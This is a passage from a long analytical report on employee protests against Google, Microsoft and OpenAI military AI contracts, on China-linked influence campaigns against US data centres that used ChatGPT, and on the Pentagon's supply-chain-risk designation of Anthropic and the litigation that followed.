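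Google made the agreement anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the armed forces, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The agreement allows any lawful use. It includes a statement that Google's technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, added that Google has to remove any technical safeguard that blocks something lawful the government wants to do.

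Several researchers then left. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June and later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. Andreas Kirsch resigned in early October, arguing that Google's oversight was not good enough for classified military use, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Liguori left later that month in protest at current military contracts, not over the danger of a future AI catastrophe, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

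Liguori told the BBC that staff feared retaliation. Google replied that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Both statements may be accurate, because the policy does not reassure employees who remember the 2024 dismissals. IBTimes UK also cautions that the reports do not show Google's models choosing targets on their own.

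On 12 November two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support at DeepMind to trigger a ballot. About 1,000 employees would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Recognition would make it harder for Google to ignore the unions, but might not give them a say over military contracts. British law generally requires an employer to negotiate with a recognised union over pay, hours and holidays, but not over its choice of customers.

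The protesters have had more success on a smaller issue. Breese credits Liguori with helping to make Google back down over preventing former staff from speaking out. This could help future protests, because former staff may be the only people willing to describe a secret contract.

### Why Google's employees lost leverage

The most important change may be that the 2026 agreement covers Gemini, the general-purpose model that Google also sells to other customers, whereas Maven needed software for a particular military purpose. An engineer who makes Gemini better at reading documents improves it for the Pentagon as well. Gemini's developers would have to stop working on the company's main AI product to withhold their labour from the armed forces. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways".

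Employees also have less bargaining power in the job market. A former Google employee who resigned over Maven blamed cost-cutting and layoffs, and said that companies now hope AI can replace some engineers. This applies more to ordinary software engineers than to people like Turner, because leading AI researchers are still scarce. But Google may accept losing a few researchers to keep the contract.

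Organising has also become harder. According to the same former employee, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. The DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon deal because Google had never clearly told them, and that some had not heard of the letter.

The penalty for refusing has risen too. In 2018 Google gave up Maven and lost some business. After Anthropic was designated a supply chain risk in 2026, Google's managers could tell staff that refusal might endanger much more than one contract. They could also point out that Google was only one of eight companies in the Pentagon's May agreements, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. If one company refuses, the other seven can do much of the work.

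That last argument shows only that a refusal by Google alone might not change what the armed forces can do. A refusal by several companies could, which is why the February letter asked two rivals to act together. The plan failed when OpenAI reached its own agreement.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Israel intercepted millions of calls with its own equipment, stored them in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*.

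Microsoft employees and outside activists objected to this work, and the company opened a formal review within days of the Guardian's report. According to Lawfare, executives told Israeli officials that they had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft "is not in the business of facilitating the mass surveillance of civilians". On 25 September, 50 days after the report, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) describes the evidence behind the decision as preliminary.

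The published evidence seems to have mattered more than any threat by employees to leave. Managers cannot dismiss a detailed newspaper report as they can a protester's claim that the company is helping to spy on civilians, especially when their own review supports parts of the report. In SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military's access to some cloud services* (2025), Smith likewise presents the decision as a response to the Guardian's report. The employees may still have helped by keeping the subject in the news and making it harder for Microsoft to do nothing.

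Microsoft also told the Israeli ministry that it was enforcing its terms of service, which let it act without renouncing military customers or admitting that the protesters were right about its wider work. Google would find it harder to do the same in Israel if the Nimbus contract prevents it from refusing service to a particular government body.

Microsoft withdrew only specified subscriptions and services. On 10 October Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups published a letter asking the company to suspend all business that contributes to serious abuses by the Israeli military and other Israeli government bodies. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* reports that people at Microsoft were among those who signed letters in 2026 urging technology companies to limit or reject contracts that would allow mass surveillance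 or fully autonomous weapons. Microsoft continued to take on defence work, and joined the Pentagon's classified-network agreements in May 2026.

### OpenAI's change of terms

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, just after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. Within hours, nearly 100 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting the limits Anthropic had defended, according to Hvylya, which cites The Atlantic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal.

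Opinion inside OpenAI was divided. Briefly's *Here's what current and former OpenAI employees are saying* quotes one person who thought the contract probably gave stronger guarantees than Anthropic had ever had, but who admitted not knowing all the details of Anthropic's contract.

Many users reacted angrily. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from the app data company Sensor Tower that the number of people deleting the ChatGPT app in the United States rose by 295% on 28 February from the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Anthropic's Claude rose to first place in Apple's American App Store, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. The figures do not show how many people switched from ChatGPT to Claude.

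The 295% increase means that almost four times as many people deleted the ChatGPT app as on the previous day, not that most users left. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes it each day, about four in 1,000 would have done so that day. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% that Saturday and a further 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week, so much of the drop was probably the usual weekend dip. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on Monday. The reaction seriously embarrassed OpenAI but did not threaten its survival.

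OpenAI changed the terms on 2 March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the original wording allows all lawful purposes but rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The additions prohibit intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought on the open market. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

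The clause on bought data is a real improvement. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies may lawfully buy data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance. A ban on unlawful surveillance alone would still have allowed this. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are open to dispute, and the new clauses protect only Americans.

The March additions did not change the terms on weapons. The contract forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the policies in force when it was signed, but the published sentence on human control gives no date. OpenAI also points out that its models run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is a useful practical limit, but a model in a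 data centre could still help choose targets before anyone launches a weapon.

Employees, customers and outside critics all pressured OpenAI within the same few days, so it is impossible to say which mattered most. Customers probably had more influence than they did at Google, because ChatGPT is OpenAI's best-known product and a popular rival had just refused the Pentagon's terms. The concession was also easy to make because, according to OpenAI, the Pentagon already regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. Google's agreement attracted less public attention, although Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, judged it "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

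### Surveys of AI professionals

Petitions show what the signatories think, but not how many of their colleagues agree. Aiken and her colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to find out by emailing about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies between March and May 2020, of whom 160 (4%) responded.

The main question was whether respondents generally felt negative, neutral or positive about working on an AI project funded by a Pentagon grant or contract. Of the 140 people who answered it, 38% were positive, nearly 40% neutral and less than a quarter negative. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 38% would be about 8 percentage points. The larger problem is that the 96% of invitees who did not respond may hold different views.

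In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read about one of five hypothetical Pentagon contracts and said whether they would work on it. The share willing to do so was 86% for a project to predict extreme weather in the United States and 42% for augmented reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in combat. These groups had only 21 and 19 people, so the percentages are imprecise, but a 44-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

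Aiken and colleagues then asked what respondents would do if their employer bid for the contract. Across all five versions, 36% would consider asking to join the project and 20% would consider avoiding it. Very few would consider resigning or protesting in public. If these responses are typical, petitions and resignations reflect only part of employees' reluctance, and a company may struggle to staff a combat project even when nobody complains openly.

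A later CSET article compares this survey with a 2021 survey by the research organisation RAND. (The article dates the Georgetown survey to 2019 and gives it 164 responses, but the original report is more authoritative.) RAND received responses from 1,178 software engineers, a response rate of only 1.1%. Most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. The employees who signed the February 2026 letters had a similar objection.

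Both surveys predate the classified agreements of 2026, so they don't measure what AI professionals think of those agreements. A more recent poll by the advocacy group ARI (2026) found that three quarters of 2,200 American adults supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it did not specifically survey AI professionals. ARI has an interest in this result, but the poll is some evidence that the protesters' two main demands are popular.

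### A check on use or a risk to supply

Supporters of the protests argue that employees may be the only people outside government who know enough to object, because the public cannot see classified contracts and the people who build a model know its faults better than most officials do. Kirsch said current models were "not robust enough" for classified military work. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, has raised a similar concern, asking whether the rush to deploy AI is coming at the expense of rigorous testing.

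Trusilo and Danks make a moral argument for the same position. They hold that AI developers are partly responsible for any use they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they did not intend it. Developers can reduce that responsibility by taking precautions, such as monitoring how people use their systems in conflicts and reporting what they find. If Google cannot monitor its models on classified networks, its employees have a stronger case for refusing the work or demanding firm contractual limits. But developers' responsibility for a product does not establish who should decide how an army uses it.

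Critics reply that this decision belongs to elected governments, not Google's engineers, and that soldiers may die if they lack a tool that their enemies have. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has warned that the country will be "in trouble" if big technology companies turn their backs on the Pentagon. These are good arguments against letting employees dictate military policy, but most of the protesters have asked only that their own employer refuse certain work, and a company in a free market may normally choose its customers.

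An army may lose a service it relies on, and how serious that is depends on how much warning it gets. Google let the Maven contract run out, which gave the Pentagon time to find other suppliers. Microsoft disabled Unit 8200's services less than two months after the first report, which could have caused problems for a unit that depended on them for legitimate operations. A contract could reduce the risk by listing forbidden uses clearly and requiring notice before the supplier withdraws for any other reason.

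Resignations could do more damage than petitions if the people who leave are hard to replace. OpenAI's agreement relies on engineers with security clearances who work alongside government users. If five of a company's 20 such engineers resigned, it would lose a quarter of the team, and each replacement would need a clearance. A petition signed by a thousand people in other departments would not interrupt the service. No resignation at Google or OpenAI is known to have interrupted a military operation.

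### Claims of foreign direction

The published accounts of the protests give no sign of foreign direction, though their writers were not looking for it. They describe employees who signed letters, resigned under their own names, joined established British unions and worked with an open campaign, No Tech for Apartheid. Senior managers also signed the 2026 letter to Pichai. A foreign government that wanted to weaken the American armed forces would have reason to encourage these protests, but that is not evidence that one did.

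A government could secretly fund a campaign or use false accounts to spread its message, even if employees organise it openly. Proving this would take evidence such as payments, instructions or accounts traced to a state. Researchers have documented covert foreign campaigns about American data centres, but those campaigns are not evidence of who organised the protests inside Google or Microsoft. An employee's nationality is not evidence of foreign influence either. Liguori, for example, is an Italian who worked in London, and she explained publicly how she came to oppose her employer's contracts.

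## Covert online campaigns against American data centres

Foreign operators can also try to turn the public against technology companies by posing as ordinary citizens. In June 2026 OpenAI said it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably run from China, that had produced posts about American technology policy. One group blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. In August the social network X reported finding accounts with the same message. Almost nobody seems to have read the posts, but some politicians used the reports to cast doubt on local opposition to data centres.

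### The two groups of ChatGPT accounts

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators asked ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese for short comments and images, mostly in English. They used VPNs because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. Accounts on X then posted the results under American-sounding names such as Thomas Jackson and Patricia Robinson, according to Tom's Hardware's *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm*.

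Much of the material was true. The operators asked for comic strips based on a regional newspaper's report about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. Their posts linked to real articles about auctions held by PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. In the auction for 2027/2028, the price hit its cap of $333.44 per megawatt-day and PJM still fell short of its reliability target, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. At that price, a household that draws 2 kilowatts at peak times would pay about $240 a year if its supplier passed on the whole cost. The operators argued in their posts that data centres had pushed up demand and that ordinary families would pay for it. Many Americans make the same argument, but the people shown as running these accounts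 were invented.

OpenAI believes that the operators worked in the social media team of a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments. It does not fully explain how it reached this view, but the operators had used ChatGPT to edit their work reports. One report, about Facebook, recommended building believable personas with details of daily life, keeping back-up accounts and buying advertisements. The group also asked ChatGPT to write insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but it refused. A contractor for the Chinese state is more likely to harass dissidents than an ordinary spammer is.

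The evidence does not show that a government ordered the posts about data centres. OpenAI names neither the company nor its clients, and a contractor may have chosen the subject on its own. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, goes further and describes the operators as working on behalf of Beijing.

The second group, which OpenAI calls "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons accusing the United States of seeking technological dominance. It asked for the cartoons to show President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

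OpenAI also connected this group to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. Those accounts repeatedly amplified the accounts that posted the group's material. Accounts from both sets also quoted the same post by a stranger within a few hours of each other. The accounts that quoted it were all created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

### The Breakout Scale

In 2020 the researcher Ben Nimmo published the Breakout Scale, which uses six categories to compare influence operations by how far their material spreads. In Category One, the material stays in one community on one platform. In Category Two, it either reaches several communities on one platform or appears on several platforms without catching on. In Category Three, it catches on across several platforms. In Category Four, mainstream media repeat it, and in Category Five, celebrities do. Category Six is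 for operations that lead to a policy change or another concrete response, or that call for violence.

OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One because it found the activity on only one platform and most posts drew little or no response. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), a separate case page, gives that campaign no rating, although OpenAI's full report says that it had no meaningful breakout either. According to OpenAI, the operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" posted on several platforms, so Category Two might fit them better even if their posts had no audience.

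The scale measures how far an operation spreads, which is easier to observe than whether it persuades people. If a fake account convinced a few dozen residents of one county just before a planning vote, it could affect a project even though the operation stayed in Category One. A rating also describes an operation at only one moment. The contractor's work reports stressed keeping accounts alive for a long time, and accounts with no followers now may gain an audience later.

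### X's announcement and an outside check

On 27 August X said it had found a network of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about AI and energy "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate". X did not say how it had linked the accounts to China, how many people had seen the posts, or what the other accounts were doing.

Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched for the posts in a Clemson database that keeps material from suspended accounts, using an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", from the screenshots X had published. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 of the accounts, none of which had drawn any engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said. He thought X had probably suspended the accounts before they could gain followers.

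Linvill's search would have missed posts without the hashtag, and 59 accounts are less than a third of the 200. His data also cannot show who ran the accounts, but they are the best public evidence of the campaign's reach and are consistent with OpenAI's earlier findings.

X and OpenAI had probably found the same operation. According to TNW, Linvill said some of the posts X showed had already appeared in OpenAI's June report and called the two cases "very, very clearly connected". Counting them as separate campaigns would exaggerate the activity.

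Both companies also have an interest in how Americans see data centres, because OpenAI and Musk's AI businesses need them to train and run their models. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with a "vested interest". This is a good reason to want the underlying data. However, OpenAI admitted that the campaign had failed, a conclusion that would have been less useful to it if it wanted to blame China for the opposition.

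Twitter (now X) used to give outside researchers the posts it removed. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes six Chinese and Iranian networks that she and her colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory examined in 2022. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets about that year's American elections, and 84% of them received no likes. But one tweet drew 31,303 responses, so an average would have hidden the operation's only real success. X has not released the data needed to check its 200 accounts in the same way.

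### Graphika and the midterm elections

Graphika, a New York company that analyses social networks, has been tracking opposition to data centres on several platforms, according to *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. Graphika's *The #Americans*, dated 30 October 2026, described Chinese activity concerning the midterm elections. Its main findings do not mention data centres, but they show what similar operators were doing late in the year.

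Graphika found three sets of accounts on X linked to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China network. Some posed as American voters, and they took positions across the political spectrum. Posts in all three sets contained full-width punctuation, the wider marks that a Chinese-language keyboard produces. Most responses to the posts came from other accounts in the same set.

One account had more than 200,000 followers and a history of posts about Philippine culture. Graphika could not tell whether the operators had hijacked or bought it. The main problem of the data-centre campaign was that it had no audience. Taking over an established account could solve this, though followers who came for Philippine culture may ignore posts about American politics. Linvill saw "no chance" that Spamouflage would tip a real political debate, according to the Associated Press' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage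 accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026). He thought it had been more effective at silencing Chinese people abroad by harassing them.

### Telling manipulation from real opposition

A post that says data centres raise electricity bills could come from a worried Maryland resident or a contractor in China. The wording may be identical and the linked article may be genuine in both cases. X did not call any of the claims false. Investigators therefore have to look at who posts, pays for and coordinates the material.

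To find out who runs an account, a platform can check internet addresses, login times and devices shared with other accounts. Outsiders cannot see these records, but they can compare accounts across platforms and look for sudden changes of subject or stolen photographs. Any of these signs can mislead, as can details of typing. Full-width punctuation, for example, may come from a Chinese American who types English on a Chinese-language keyboard. DiResta points out that even strong technical evidence may show only which country an account was run from, not whether a government was involved.

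Payment is harder to trace, and foreign money alone does not prove deception. Several think tanks close to Trump and the technology industry have alleged a coordinated foreign campaign against data centres, citing grants from foreign donors to American environmental groups, according to The Insider's *В администрации Трампа объявили протесты против ИИ-дата-центров китайской пропагандой, не приведя доказательств*, which summarises Washington Post reporting. The groups rejected the accusation. A public grant to an organisation that campaigns under its own name may raise questions about influence, but it differs from secretly paying people to pretend to be residents.

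Timing can reveal coordination even when the content is innocent. In an earlier study of posts about tariffs, Graphika found that accounts in one network had linked to the same Le Monde article 87 times in 19 minutes. The article was real, but unconnected users were unlikely to share it that often by chance. Coordination alone does not prove manipulation, because a residents' association may ask its members to post on the same evening. The case for manipulation becomes strong when the accounts also hide who runs them.

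Fake accounts can share real people's work without their knowledge. The Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site, published one of the articles in X's screenshots. Its owner said he had no relationship with the accounts and had not paid for the promotion, according to Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*.

### How politicians and developers used the findings

Some of the accusations came before OpenAI's report. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that foreign propaganda was bombarding places where companies wanted to build data centres. Kevin O'Leary, an investor with a large project in Utah, claimed that Chinese accounts were behind the protests and that a resistance fund held hundreds of millions of dollars. His own team could identify only tens of thousands of dollars in possibly foreign funding.

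In June, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on foreign campaigns against data centres. Their letter cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or blocked about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). That figure covers all opposition, so it does not measure the effect of foreign propaganda.

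X's announcement prompted larger claims. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman who founded a group that promotes AI safeguards, told Deseret News (2026), "It's not just 200; it's probably 200,000". X had reported 200,000 accounts in the whole network, but had found only 200 posting about data centres. Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania wrote that China wanted Americans "afraid to build". On 31 August Trump said that China "could not be happier" with the movement against data centres, according to The Western Journal's *X Caught a 200K-Account Chinese Bot Farm* (2026). Even if he is right, that does not show that China created the movement.

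Local opponents say their objections are their own. Residents fighting a Google project in Oklahoma and an xAI project in Tennessee said they paid for their lawsuits with small donations, collected at barbecues and door to door. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had supported data centres before he halted about 1,800 projects. He agreed that China was trying to influence the debate but said he had acted after listening to constituents.

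In early August, a University of Pennsylvania survey found that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points from February and March. Ninety posts that nobody read in January cannot explain that rise. Other foreign campaigns may have gone undetected, but anyone who says that China caused the opposition needs evidence that such a campaign reached people.

Ryan Fedasiuk, an analyst at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, thinks Chinese propaganda about data centres is a real problem, but that telling opponents China bought their opinions is a losing political message. The accusation also leaves the residents' complaint unanswered, since the existence of the Chinese accounts has no bearing on whether the complaint is true.

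China's embassy in Washington told Reuters (2026) that it was not familiar with OpenAI's research and that China opposed "groundless attacks or smears". The embassy did not address any of the evidence, though OpenAI had published neither the work reports nor the company's name. In *Texas governor rejects X's claim of Chinese influence in US data‑center debate* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, a Chinese academic accused Washington of blaming China for its own internal disputes. The article quoted Abbott's denial that China had influenced his decision but left out his remark that China was trying to influence the debate.

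### Military use or American AI in general

The data-centre posts that OpenAI and X describe complain about household bills and company profits, and none mentions the armed forces. Iran, by contrast, cited military work when it struck Amazon's data centres. The lack of military references in the posts is weak evidence of motive, however, because someone who wanted to slow down military AI might still talk about electricity bills if that was more likely to persuade people.

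The posts attacked data centres in general, without singling out companies that work for the Pentagon. Slower construction might eventually affect the armed forces, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply them, but the posts would also have hurt developers with no military customers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) describes the possible aim as hindering American competitiveness in AI.

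The campaign singled out OpenAI in its false claims about leaked user data, which began in late 2025, a few months after the company won its first large Pentagon contract. But the claims concerned customers' privacy, and OpenAI suggests other reasons for the timing. Trump had just announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and the Chinese Communist Party had adopted recommendations for a new five-year plan that made AI a priority. OpenAI compares the campaign to Spamouflage's attacks in 2022 on Lynas and other rare-earth companies that threatened China's dominance of their industry.

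American AI capacity in general is therefore a more likely target than military work, though the data-centre campaign may not have been that strategic. The same operators harassed dissidents and encouraged criticism of other American policies, so electricity prices may have been one convenient grievance among several. The contractor's instructions from its clients, if they exist, would show whether anyone had asked it to slow data-centre construction.

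## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

A government may also come to see a technology company it relies on as a danger. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 because the company had refused to let the armed forces use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California in August but lost in Washington in September, and the loss keeps it out of Pentagon work.

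### How the talks broke down

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. This history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the most detailed public account of the dispute. Lin found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026.

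The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that made Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

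The Pentagon held that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

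The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company. He also barred every business that works with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Several civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, began cutting off Claude within days.

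Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received a notice the next day, but Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove the company's products, in an order that Lin dates to 5 March and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates to 6 March. Either way, the deadline fell in early September, when the move to other suppliers was nearly complete.

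Talks continued after the determination. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth used two laws at once. The older, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from a time when Congress feared that a globalised electronics industry would expose military systems to attack. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Such systems include those used in intelligence, military command and weapons. The law allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts for these systems, but not to tell other agencies what to buy or to stop defence contractors from using the supplier's products in unrelated business.

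Before using § 3252, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials. He must state in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and tell Congress which measures the department considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets executive agencies exclude suppliers from contracts and subcontracts, according to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) by the American law firm Steptoe. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage certain information technology products, maliciously add functions to them, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" them. An agency normally has to give the supplier notice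 and a chance to respond before excluding it. Hegseth skipped this step by finding that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. It challenged the § 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, where suppliers bring such challenges directly, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). It challenged the § 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity in a trial court in San Francisco. Anthropic had to win both cases to become eligible for Pentagon work again, and even then the Pentagon would not have had to buy Claude.

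### The rulings

Lin ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation. The injunction left the Pentagon free to change AI suppliers by ordinary lawful means.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion. Anthropic had to make a "strong showing" that it was likely to win, and the judges also weighed the harm to each side, according to extracts published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The judges acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions". But they saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", and did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

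At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth. Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, saw no evidence of malice. She called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

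Many former officials took Anthropic's side. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists supporting briefs from former senior national security officials, former service secretaries and retired senior officers, former defence secretary Leon Panetta and 149 former judges. The only supporter it lists for the Pentagon is a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Support from retired senior officers makes it harder to dismiss Anthropic's position as hostility to the armed forces, though the number of briefs does not show who is right about the law.

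On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused § 3252. The government's lawyers conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. The company lost its claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined him and Henderson dissented. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because those conclusions concerned a different law, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The difference in law explains why the courts could disagree about malice, but not why they disagreed about free speech, where both considered much the same events.

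On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by early December.

Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably grant this one, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the dissent and Lin's contrary ruling also improve Anthropic's chances.

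### Whether a risk has to be malicious

The D.C. Circuit case depended largely on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so it must mean something similarly hostile. The majority replied that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive, and that the law concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons.

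Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which counts as manipulating Claude on the majority's reading. Katsas called this a "certainty", according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), published by the conservative site RedState. He also accepted that the company acted with "noble intentions".

According to Steptoe, Henderson thought § 4713 required the same malicious intent as § 3252. By analogy, if a railway refused to deal with anyone who may "vandalise, maliciously damage or otherwise alter" its trains, a literal reader would apply the rule to a manufacturer that openly fits a speed limiter, because that alters the train. A reader who took Henderson's approach would say the rule is obviously about vandals.

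The majority's best evidence is that Congress wrote "adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the newer one, which suggests that it wanted to cover more people. But under the majority's reading, almost any AI developer could qualify as a supply chain risk, because developers generally train their models to refuse some requests. The defence secretary could then choose which to exclude. In its petition, Anthropic calls this "virtually unchecked power", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

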